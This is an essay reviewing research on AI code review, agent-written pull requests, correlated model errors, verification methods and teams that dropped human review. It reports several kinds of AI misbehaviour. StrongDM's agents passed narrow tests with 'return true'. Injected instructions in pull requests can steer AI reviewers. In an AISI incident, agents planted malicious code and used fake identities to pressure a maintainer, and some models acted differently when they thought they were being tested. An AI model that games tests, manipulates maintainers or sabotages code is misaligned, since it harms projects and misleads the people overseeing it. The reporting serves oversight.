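*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied the AI reviewer CodeRabbit in 239 open-source projects from September 2023 to September 2025. It used developers' replies to judge the comments, which avoided the problem of matching code. Developers answered 31,073 comments, accepting 36.4%, rejecting 56.3% and discussing the rest. When CodeRabbit reported a fault in how the program worked, developers rejected 35.8% of its comments as invalid, meaning false, redundant or out of scope. When it commented on maintainability,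 they more often objected that the advice didn't fit the project's practices.

CodeRabbit had posted 332,693 comments in these projects, so more than nine in ten got no reply. Developers who disagree with a comment have more reason to reply than those who agree, who can just fix the problem. The true rejection rate could therefore be lower than 56.3%, unless developers never read most of the unanswered comments. Acceptance rose over the two years.

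### Longer conversations about AI-written code

Review conversations were also longer when a coding agent had written the code. Zhong and colleagues found that conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, and those about an agent's code were 11.8% longer, or about two comments. The count includes the agent's replies, so the increase was not all human effort. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where the pull request was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one.

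The longer conversations were less productive. Only 17.5% led directly to a related change, compared with 47.6% for human-written code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company where AI came to write about 90% of pull requests. It compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same developer, adjusting for the month and the size of the change. The AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer between the first human review and the merge, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision.

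The two results are compatible. Zhong et al. counted comments on code submitted by AI agents, so reviewers were often talking to a machine. He et al. counted rounds of revision and excluded pull requests from bots, so reviewers could put their questions to a human colleague. Both studies found a modest increase in review work per change. The number of changes mattered more, because pull requests at the company tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half.

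### Why merge rates prove little

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) looks at what happened to changes that only an AI reviewer had commented on. It draws on 3,109 pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of work by coding agents, and focuses on the 2,456 that had received comments but no formal verdict.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged |
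|---|---|---|
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% |
| Both, mostly people | 278 | 68.0% |
| Both equally | 604 | 61.1% |
| Both, mostly AI | 117 | 63.2% |
| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45.2% |

The researchers conclude that AI reviewers can't effectively replace people. This may be true, but the merge rates don't show it. For example, a stranger's coding agent might send a project a feature nobody asked for. An AI reviewer comments automatically, and the maintainers glance at the title and close the pull request a month later. It enters the table as an unsuccessful AI-only review, although the maintainers would have closed it whatever the AI reviewer had written. Maintainers do read and comment on the changes they want. Their interest could therefore account for the whole gap of 23 percentage points in merge rates.

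A high merge rate wouldn't prove that the reviews were good either, since a team that approved every change without reading it would also have one.

Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that poor comments had contributed to the failures, so they examined the 98 AI-only pull requests that projects had closed without merging. They counted a comment as useful if it contained keywords for problems such as crashes, security holes or poor performance, and checked the matches by hand. In 59 of the 98 pull requests, at most 30% of the comments counted as useful.

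This is weak evidence that AI comments are mostly noise. A warning that customers with a $50 order will see the wrong message might not qualify, because it contains none of the keywords. The keywords were meant to catch security problems, among other things, so it is odd that GitHub's security bot averaged only 27.6%. Without the same count for merged pull requests, nobody can tell whether comments on those were any better.

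### Two studies from the GPT-4 era

Yang and colleagues cite two older studies that still serve as warnings about AI review. In the first, *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied 4,335 pull requests at the appliance maker Beko, including 1,568 from after three of its software projects had begun using a reviewer based on GPT-4.

Beko made developers label each AI review comment, and they marked 73.8% as resolved. That is more than four times the adoption rate in open source, but a label takes only a click, and Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have chosen "resolved" without doing anything.

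The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Pull requests took longer to close in two of the projects, but in the third the average fell from just over six hours to just over three. There was no comparison group, and much of the data came from the summer, when many developers were on holiday, so it is hard to say how much of either change the AI reviewer caused. People wrote about as many comments as before, roughly 0.3 per pull request, and the AI reviewer added 3.65. Dealing with the extra comments could easily have slowed developers down.

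*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment, which is better suited to showing cause and effect. The researchers planted problems, ranging from duplicated code to wrong calculations, in small programs and had 29 developers complete 72 reviews. In a third of the reviews, developers worked unaided. In another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem and that the researchers passed off as AI-generated.

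Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7 for those working alone. But both groups found a median of half the planted problems, which independent developers rated as more severe than the extra ones. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who used them added few of their own. They mostly looked at the code the reviews had flagged, while those working alone searched more widely.

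The group with the complete list found nearly all the planted problems but saved no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. This result may be the most relevant one today, because as AI reviewers find more bugs, their users' situation becomes less like the second group's and more like the third's. These users should catch more serious bugs than in 2024, but may not finish any sooner if they check every comment properly. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest time saving, and none of the programs had more than 528 lines.

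Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI review only after they have submitted their own, but developers may not want this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers generally preferred getting the AI review first over asking the AI for help as needed. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

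### Company evidence from 2026

Newer studies cover better models and far more reviews, but the three discussed here didn't assign AI review at random, so none can replace the 2024 experiment.

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, the team behind the adoption figures (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects, with data up to February 2026. In most of the adoption patterns they identified, projects reached decisions faster when an AI agent started the review. But no combination of people and AI did better than people alone on both speed and quality.

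Neither the speed measure nor the quality measure is very convincing. The speed measure is days per thousand changed lines, and reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes, which can look quick on this measure even if they wait just as many days. The quality measure is a count of "review smells", which are warning signs such as a change of more than 500 lines or one reviewer examining at least half of an author's pull requests. The second smell makes sense as a warning about two friends who approve each other's work, but an AI reviewer that reads everything triggers it automatically. None of the smells shows whether a bug got through.

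A study by He and colleagues came closer to measuring that. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that got an AI review at their company rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that got a human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly. It would probably have risen if the AI reviews had been much worse than the human ones they replaced.

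This is the most encouraging result for AI review in any of these studies, but it is far from proof. The company reverses a change only when someone notices the damage and decides not to repair it, so these figures miss many bugs. Coding models also improved a great deal over the period, and better code could have hidden worse reviewing. The number of reversals per developer still rose, though by less than the number of pull requests.

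Developers are enthusiastic about AI reviews. In July and August 2026, Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company (three of the four researchers work at Microsoft). Of those asked, 78% said AI had made their reviews better and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% said slower. These are impressions, and nobody timed the reviews. The survey also showed signs of the problem that Tufano and colleagues had measured. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient, and 54% found that the AI comments missed important issues at least that often.

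People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with their queue than people who didn't, presumably because those with the longest queues are the most likely to seek help. Newman and colleagues found that the remedy developers rated highest was for the author of a change to check it, by hand or with AI, before asking a colleague to look at it. The author then deals with the false alarms, so the reviewer never sees them. One engineer wanted this to be mandatory "before you're asking my time to review the code the robot wrote".

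## What can check AI-written code if nobody reads it?

Coding agents still produce too many bad changes for a team to merge them all unchecked. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether AI-written changes are good enough for a project's maintainers to accept, and the highest score in a November 2026 comparison was 49.1%. If people stop reading the code, something else has to catch the bad changes. A second AI model can catch many of them, but it may miss the same kinds of mistakes as the first. Tests, proofs and cautious releases catch others, though none of these can show that the developer asked for the wrong thing.

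### Would a maintainer merge it?

Most coding benchmarks check only whether a change works. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, launched FrontierCode in June 2026 to apply a stricter standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives that standard as "Would the maintainer actually merge this PR [pull request]?" The research group Epoch AI explains the grading in *FrontierCode 1.1*, its page on an earlier version of the benchmark. An agent works alone to fix one issue in a copy of a real project. Its change then has to pass tests the agent has never seen and meet a maintainer's criteria, such as following the project's conventions.

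Version 2.0 came out in October. More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). The tasks need bigger changes than before and put more weight on unstated requirements. For example, an agent told about a bug in one part of a program should also look for it in neighbouring parts. The web shop's developer, who forgot the cart page, would have failed this requirement.

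| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

The scores for Fable and Carbon come from Anthropic's launch comparison, which Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The other scores come from Cognition. Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 were about ten points apart on the old version and are 28 points apart on the new one, so the models differ much more when they have to work out what a good change requires.

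Fable's 49.1% is an average mark, not the share of its changes that were fit to merge. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero, and the other changes get a weighted mark. The score would be about 49% if 60 out of 100 changes passed the blocking criteria with an average mark of 82%, or if 50 passed with an average of 98%. No change can get more than full marks, so if every task counts equally, at least 49% of Fable's changes passed the blocking criteria.

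The standard is also stricter than the projects' own. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Its audits often found subtle problems in the merged version, and one auditing agent found a security hole. Plenty of code that people have reviewed and accepted would presumably lose marks too.

Spending more on each change doesn't necessarily help. Fable cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "High" effort setting and $44.70 at the maximum, but it scored lower at the maximum than at a cheaper setting. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports the company's statement that Sol nearly matches Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at a fifth of the cost, but gives no score for either model.

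Results on private code look no better. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test on code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded 38.8% of the time, though this is a rough estimate because the test had only ten tasks.

These scores all measure an agent's first attempt. An AI reviewer could send many of the bad changes back, so a team without human readers needs to know how many bad changes get past every check.

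### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose a month's changes contain 100 bugs and an AI reviewer misses 30 of them. The team adds a second reviewer that also misses 30% of bugs. If the two make their mistakes independently, the second misses nine of the remaining 30. If they make exactly the same mistakes, all 30 get through despite the second review.

Real reviewers fall somewhere in between, if only because some bugs are harder to find than others. If 50 of the bugs are easy and 50 are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, each still misses 30 in total. But even if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, about 13 bugs get past both reviewers instead of nine, and nearly all of those are hard.

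People have this problem too. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Across a million test inputs, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent mistakes would explain, with as many as eight failing at once.

AI models have another reason to make the same mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text and code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors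 even when they came from different companies. Using a different company's model to review code therefore helps less than one might hope.

These weren't tests of code review, but CRBugBench supports the same conclusion. Three different models combined still missed about 40% of its bugs, whereas three independent reviewers that each missed 43% would together miss only 8%. Shared errors may not be the only reason for the gap.

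The overlap is a particular problem when the same model writes and reviews the code. A coding agent that checks its work fixes the mistakes it recognises before opening the pull request, and a reviewer based on the same model will probably miss many of those that remain. The model could therefore catch a much smaller share of the bugs in its own code than in a benchmark of other people's bugs.

Monperrus, who wants agents to replace mandatory human review, acknowledges this risk for security holes and suggests having a model that specialises in security approve the code. But a specialised product may use the same model as the one that wrote the code. Franzen notes that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic reserves for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards. If a team had Fable write its code and Mythos check it,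 Mythos would have largely the same blind spots as Fable.

Monperrus proposes running several agents with different models and instructions, and approving a change only if they all agree. He also wants reviewers to report when they are uncertain. Both ideas should help with bugs in code that at least one agent rejects or marks as uncertain, but they do little about bugs in code that every agent confidently approves.

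Models can also overrate their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), models judged summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could often pick out its own summaries, and models trained to recognise their own summaries better also favoured them more. Hiding who wrote a pull request may therefore not make an AI reviewer impartial. It isn't clear how far this applies to newer models or to code. A reviewer can run a program to see whether it works, but judging a summary is partly a matter of taste.

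### Tests and static analysis

A test that runs the program doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the code, so it can catch mistakes that every AI reviewer shares. For the free-shipping fix, a test could place orders of $49.99, $50 and $50.01 and check what each customer pays. If the $50 order isn't free, the code is wrong, even if the description of the change is convincing. But passing the test only shows that those three orders work, and the cart page could still be wrong.

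It matters who writes the tests. A coding agent that misreads the offer as starting above $50 can write the rule with `>`, then write a test to check that a $50 order is charged for shipping, and the test will pass despite the mistake. An agent may also tailor its code to the tests it can see, or loosen a test that keeps failing.

FrontierCode avoids this problem by hiding its tests from the agent, and a company can do the same. A colleague or a different model could write tests from the customer's complaint before anyone starts on the fix, and store them where the coding agent can't read or edit them. Hidden tests become less effective if the agent gets unlimited attempts, because each pass or failure can reveal something about what they check. Even with hidden tests, someone has to think of testing the cart page.

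Static analysis examines code without running it. A type checker, for instance, reports an error if a program compares an order total with the word "fifty". Such tools reach parts of the program that no test covers, and they apply the same checks every time. But they look for known kinds of mistakes, so they can miss a `>` that should be `>=`, since both are valid code.

Automated checking also has a mathematical limit. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no tool can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. Any tool that looks for faults in behaviour must therefore miss some, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no answer. Developers who get too many false alarms stop reading the warnings, much as they do with AI reviewers.

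### Proving the code correct

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible order. The developer writes a specification in a formal language, stating that shipping is free for any total of $50 or more and charged at the standard rate for any smaller total. A person or an agent then writes a proof that the code meets this specification, and a small program checks every step. The checker rejects any proof with a gap, so nobody has to trust the agent.

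Researchers at the University of Utah fed randomly generated programs to a range of C compilers and found bugs in all of them (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). One of the compilers was CompCert, much of which its developers had proved correct. Its bugs were in the unproved parts, and about six years of processor time spent testing the then-latest version found no wrong translations.

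Proving code correct has been too expensive for most companies. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code. AI should make proofs much cheaper, because an agent can keep trying until the checker accepts one. But a proof only covers what is in the specification. The shop's proof about shipping charges doesn't cover the message on the cart page or whether the checkout takes 30 seconds to load.

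### Releasing to a few customers first

A team can also accept that some bugs will get through and try to limit the damage. It releases the new version to perhaps 1% of customers, watches for errors or odd changes in sales, and returns to the old version if something looks wrong. Cursor's Rollouts agent does part of this work.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike skipped this step and sent a faulty update to all its customers at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed by then, and many of them needed repair by hand. CrowdStrike had checked the update automatically before release, but in its review of the incident it found that the checking program had a bug.

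Gradual release works well for common faults that show up in the figures, but much less well for rare ones. Suppose the web shop takes 20,000 orders a day and a bug overcharges one customer in 10,000. A trial with 1% of customers covers 200 orders a day, so the team would see, on average, one overcharged customer every 50 days. The wrong message on the cart page might never show up in any figure. Returning to the old version also can't undo some kinds of harm, such as customers' passwords being leaked and copied.

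### When the specification is wrong

Suppose the shop's owner wants free shipping for customers who pay at least $50. The developer asks an agent for free shipping on orders of $50 or more. A customer puts $60 of goods in her cart, uses a $20 coupon and pays $40. The agent's code applies the rule to the $60 total before the coupon, so she gets free shipping and the shop loses money.

This change could pass every check. The tests confirm that a $60 order ships free, the static analyser reports no problems, and the proof shows that the code follows the rule for every total. When the team releases the change to a few customers, more orders ship free, as expected. These checks compare the code with the request, or with expectations that people drew from it, but they don't compare the request with what the owner wanted, because the owner never wrote that down. A good AI reviewer might ask whether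 coupons count, but it would still need someone who knows the answer.

The same kind of mistake contributed to two deaths in 1993, when an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. The plane had landed on a wet runway in a crosswind, with one side touching down first. As its specification required, the software held back the spoilers and reverse thrust for about nine seconds, because the landing didn't yet meet the conditions for being on the ground. The pilots had also come in too fast.

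Monperrus expects developers to spend more time writing precise requirements, and a team that stops reading code would have to read its specifications more carefully. The shipping rule takes only one sentence to specify, but a large system could take thousands of lines, and reviewing those could become a bottleneck too. Agents don't yet reliably supply what a specification leaves out. Cognition reports that they struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unstated constraints.

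### Deliberate harm

Some bad changes are deliberate. A pull request can contain instructions aimed at an AI reviewer, which may follow them instead of judging the code. Monperrus says that no defence fully prevents this, and that human reviewers don't face the problem. Requiring several AI reviewers to agree helps only if the same text doesn't work on all of them.

A coding agent can also be the attacker. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). In its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute attributed both acts to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and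 said that no harm had resulted.

Cyber Daily reported that the institute had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. According to Anthropic's assessment of the incident, the model also had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. These conditions were unusual, so the episode is weak evidence of how often agents attack projects during ordinary coding work.

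The institute's follow-up tests are harder to dismiss. When it reran the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. Yet when asked separately, it often described attacking as harmful. This is mildly encouraging for AI review, because a model that would write a malicious change might still flag one when asked to judge it. It also suggests that an agent's stated opinions don't reliably predict its conduct. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also more often described the scenario as a test, so they might behave worse when they treat a situation as real.

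Requiring human approval isn't a complete defence either, since the agent was trying to get it. People have used the same tactic on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Accounts that were probably fake pressed its volunteer maintainer to accept more help, and the contributor who then gained his trust planted a back door. The project's own review missed it, but Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in the released software in March 2024 after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual.

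### Letting AI approve changes alone

Since AI reviewers tend to miss the same bugs, a team will probably gain more from a test that runs the code than from a third AI reviewer. For the shop's help page, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, an AI reviewer and a gradual release seem a reasonable substitute for a human reader. The checkout code needs at least hidden tests, and preferably a proof that it follows the rules about money. Even then, an AI reviewer's approval is weak evidence against a flaw that the model that wrote the code can't detect, and one such flaw in payment code can be very expensive.

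The July incident adds the condition that, however many bugs a reviewer finds, an agent shouldn't be able to approve its own changes, edit the tests or create accounts that can do either. Someone outside the agent's control has to set those permissions, and someone who knows what the shop's owner wants has to approve the specification.

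## Should human review end, and who has ended it?

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, thinks people should stop reviewing most code. In his June 2026 paper, he argues that AI agents can serve every purpose of review, that people who read AI-written code provide only the appearance of assurance, and that human review is no longer worthwhile. A few teams had stopped requiring human review months earlier. Amazon instead required more of it after a series of outages, though it disputes how much AI contributed to them.

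In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus makes a less radical proposal than the title suggests. Agents would still review every change, and people would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. An agent's sign-off would be enough for the vast majority of changes, such as small features, bug fixes and refactoring. Monperrus relies on earlier studies and ran no experiment of his own.

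He also leaves to people any change whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given. This exception could be large. The web shop change looked like a routine feature, but it depended on whether free shipping should be applied before or after a coupon. Nobody noticed that the request left this out, so nobody would have sent the change to a person.

### Can agents serve every purpose?

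Monperrus lists four purposes of review: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. His case is strongest on style, much of which automatic tools handled long before AI.

On defects, he points out that a person reads a diff, while an agent can also read the full files, the tests and the code's history, with the same care at any hour. But his main evidence comes from SWE-bench, where agents went from fixing under 2% of reported problems to over 70% in about two years. That test gives agents a known problem to fix, so it doesn't measure whether they can notice unreported ones, as a reviewer must. He cites work from 2022 and 2023 for the claim that AI comments are as good as those of trained reviewers.

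CRBugBench, which came out after his paper, is better evidence. It gives teams a good reason to add an agent to code review but not to remove the person, since even the best agent missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught.

Monperrus accepts that agents miss bugs, and that they may silently approve a change where an unsure person would speak up. He proposes requiring several independent agents to agree, and training them to admit uncertainty. Independence can be hard to achieve. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) notes that every reviewer in Anthropic's published account of its review process is Claude, including the agents that vote on the findings.

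paddo has a model from another company review changes after Claude has. In five weeks of logs, 51 of these second reviews covered a change that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 found a serious bug. In one case the program counted a refund twice after a payment timed out. The numbers are rough. One large pull request supplied 12 of the 29, some code changed between the two reviews, and Claude itself judged which findings were real. Mixing models also helped much less in CRBugBench. Still, paddo's logs support Monperrus's preference for different models, and they suggest that approval by several copies of one model doesn't meet his own standard.

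To pass on knowledge, Monperrus would have agents write explanations and summaries whenever a change merges. He concedes that teams may lose the informal conversations in which people learn things nobody writes down, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to compensate. Anthropic's Claude Code team seems less worried. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team says nobody keeps a complete picture of its code in their head. That is probably true of most large programs, whoever wrote them, but the colleague at the web shop still needed a partial picture to remember the cart page.

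Monperrus never explains how agents would keep a team aware of changes, and discusses security at that point instead. An agent can send everyone a summary, but that doesn't help if nobody opens it.

### Is reading AI-written code only for show?

A coding agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines with a subtle mistake in them. Monperrus expects that a person will approve such a change because it looks right, the tests pass and proper scrutiny would take too long. He cites a 2015 talk summary by Czerwonka and colleagues for this, so it can't show how people review the work of coding agents.

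Anthropic has more recent evidence of rubber-stamping, although it isn't about code review. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs certain commands, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a careful user would approve most of them too. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A developer may get hundreds of permission requests a day, while plans arrive less often and are about something the developer cares about. People seem able to scrutinise an AI's work if they are asked to make a few important decisions instead of many small ones.

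This fits Monperrus's proposal better than his argument for it. If reading AI-written code gave no real assurance, it would give none for high-risk changes either, and he would have little reason beyond legal responsibility to keep people reviewing those changes. His argument makes more sense as a warning about tired reviewers with long queues, which a team can address by giving them less to read.

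### Do the costs exceed the benefits?

Monperrus writes that human review has already passed the point where it is worth doing, but he doesn't calculate where that point is. He calls agents' reviews "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable", which overstates their speed and consistency. The best agent in CRBugBench took almost ten minutes per review, and a model can find a bug on one run and miss it on the next. Agents are still much faster than a colleague who doesn't get to the change until the next day.

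The larger difficulty is that the benefit of human review depends on the change. Suppose a review takes half an hour, or $50 of someone's time, and one review in 100 catches a bug that the agent missed. The company is then paying $5,000 for each extra bug caught. Hardly any mistake on the web shop's help page costs that much, so human review isn't worth the money there. It is worth the money for the checkout code, where a bug that overcharges every customer for a weekend could cost far more than $5,000.

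Yang and colleagues, who built CRBugBench, concluded that letting agents work without human supervision is justified only for narrow, low-consequence changes. Monperrus would let agents approve everything that doesn't cross a risk threshold. Both would have an agent approve a corrected typo and a person approve a new payment system. For changes in between, Yang and colleagues want evidence of safety before an agent approves them alone, whereas Monperrus would involve a person only if there were a sign of danger.

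How much this matters depends on how well a team can judge the risk of a change before anyone reads it. The free-shipping fix adds only one character, but the line it changes affects the price of every order. A classifier that measured risk by size would let the fix skip human review, unless it also took into account which files handle money.

### Architecture and accountability

Critics could say that only experienced people can tell whether a change suits a program's long-term design. Monperrus grants that AI may not yet understand a system well enough to judge this, but replies that pull request reviews rarely cover long-term design anyway, and that it belongs in design documents and separate architecture reviews. The studies of what reviewers comment on largely support him. But a design can also decay through hundreds of small changes, each too minor for a separate review, and OpenAI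 had this problem when it let agents write a whole product.

On accountability, he admits that an agent may not realise that a change to data collection breaks users' reasonable expectations of privacy. He also admits that the law assumes a named person made the decision. He would deal with ethical questions when the team sets the requirements and again after release, and have agents pass uncertain or high-risk changes to people. This is his weakest answer, because an agent that doesn't recognise a privacy problem won't be uncertain about it and so has no reason to ask anyone.

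A company can still name someone who is responsible for each change, as Osmani recommends. But a person who hasn't read the change can't say much about why it went wrong, beyond why they trusted the checks.

### "Already dead"

Thorsten Ball (2026), a programmer and author of books on building interpreters and compilers, went further than Monperrus. "Code review will die. I mean: it's already dead," he wrote that September in *What I believe about the future of software development*. He added that some of his predictions had long been true at companies like Amp, which makes a coding agent.

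Ball thinks people will soon be unable to find a problem in a model's code within a reasonable time. Ball expects them to review "the system and its composition" instead, outside pull requests and without reading every line. At the web shop, someone might look at a map of the program, see that two separate parts decide who gets free shipping, and ask for one to be deleted. This would remove the cause of the cart page bug, though customers might already have seen the wrong message.

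Ball offers no data, and "already dead" is wrong as a description of the industry. People still reviewed about two-thirds of pull requests in 2026 at the company that He and colleagues studied, and FrontierCode's maintainers can still find many problems in the best models' changes. Ball's forecast is harder to dismiss because models have improved so fast. But he also expects most bugs to come from people asking for the wrong thing, which would still require a lot of human judgement. And he thinks the new kind of software will take a generation to replace the old, which is much slower than Musk's "swiftly".

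### StrongDM's software factory

The clearest case of a team ending human review is at StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can access a company's systems. Its three-person AI team started in July 2025. Two of the team's rules are that people may not write code or review it, according to co-founder Justin McCarthy's *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026).

The team soon found that tests weren't enough, because its agents learned to pass narrow ones by writing `return true`, which reports success whatever happens. So the team wrote "scenarios", stories about what a user is trying to do, and often kept them outside the code the agents work on. A language model judges the results of many runs, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user, instead of marking one test as passed or failed.

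Agents built working imitations of six services that StrongDM's software connects to, including Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta, to run the scenarios. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these copies without hitting usage limits or breaking anything real. A copy that behaves differently from the real Okta would give false confidence. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, told the agents to make them fully compatible with the most popular software libraries for connecting to each service.

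The developer Simon Willison visited StrongDM's AI team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations in which many simulated employees asked for access. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes how the visit impressed him, but also says that security software is the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code. A satisfaction score of 97% might be fine for a shop's search box, but in software that controls permissions, the other 3% could include a dismissed employee who can still open the payroll.

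McCarthy reports no figures for bugs, security holes or incidents, so his account shows that a team can work this way, but not how reliable or secure the software is. The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room for improvement. Willison put that at $20,000 a month, and said the method would interest him far less if it cost that much. The money pays for writing the code as well as checking it, but the expense weakens the idea that giving up human review is cheap.

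Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects instead that the approach upends how people assign responsibility for what software does. StrongDM's customers rely on security code that no one at the company has read.

### A million lines at OpenAI

A team at OpenAI built a product in which the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. Ryan Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that the project reached about a million lines in five months, through roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. The team grew from three engineers to seven. Lopopolo estimates that the work would have taken ten times as long by hand.

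People on the team may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents do almost all of the reviewing. Codex checks its own change, gets reviews from other agents, and revises the change until they all approve it. Codex often merges the change itself.

The volume of code shows why the team didn't insist on reading everything. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each. Lopopolo reports 3.5 pull requests a day for each engineer, which makes more than 2,300 lines a day. One of the books that Entropic Thoughts cites gives 50 lines every ten minutes as the upper limit for careful review. At that rate, reading one engineer's daily output would take nearly eight hours.

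Instead of reading the code, the team made the program easy for agents to inspect. Codex can start a separate copy of the app for each change, click through it in a browser, and search its logs. It can also record videos of a bug and of the app working after the fix. Automatic rules control which parts of the program may depend on which others, and the error messages include instructions for fixing violations.

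These checks didn't prevent the slow decay that Monperrus's critics worry about. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including bad ones, and the engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Later they wrote down their principles and had agents regularly check the code for departures from them. Most of the resulting clean-up changes take a person less than a minute to review. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how well the design of such a program stays coherent over years.

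He describes the product as an internal beta with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers. A bug annoys colleagues, who can report it and get a quick fix. He writes that merging with so few barriers would be irresponsible where agents produced less, and that others shouldn't expect the same results without similar investment. Like McCarthy, he doesn't say how many bugs there were. A reply on Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, accepts the achievement but argues that such systems should direct human attention to where it matters most and need not try to eliminate it.

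### One person, who can be the author

Anthropic's Claude Code team is a more informative example because its product has many users and the team publishes a measure of what went wrong. The team hasn't ended human review. Wang and two colleagues describe its goal as merging most pull requests with at most one person involved, who can be the author. If that person is the author, they may have read the change, but no other person has reviewed it.

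From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the team may still have undone more changes in total. For example, undoing 5% of 1,000 merges means 50 changes, while undoing 3% of 2,000 means 60. Better coding models could also explain the improvement, as they could at the company that He and colleagues studied, and the count leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

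The team tracks how many human approvals each change gets and how long each change waits for a person. It treats any rise in reversals or incidents as a sign that it has cut human review too far. Some code needs human review whatever the classifier decides. paddo's summary of the rules includes billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the tests. The updater is a sensible choice because a bug there could stop the team from sending users a fix.

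Anthropic's position on approvals has shifted quickly. When the company introduced its reviewer in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, it said the tool wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". By 24 November, customers could let Claude approve pull requests in a beta release, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*.

### Do 84% of AI-written changes go unread?

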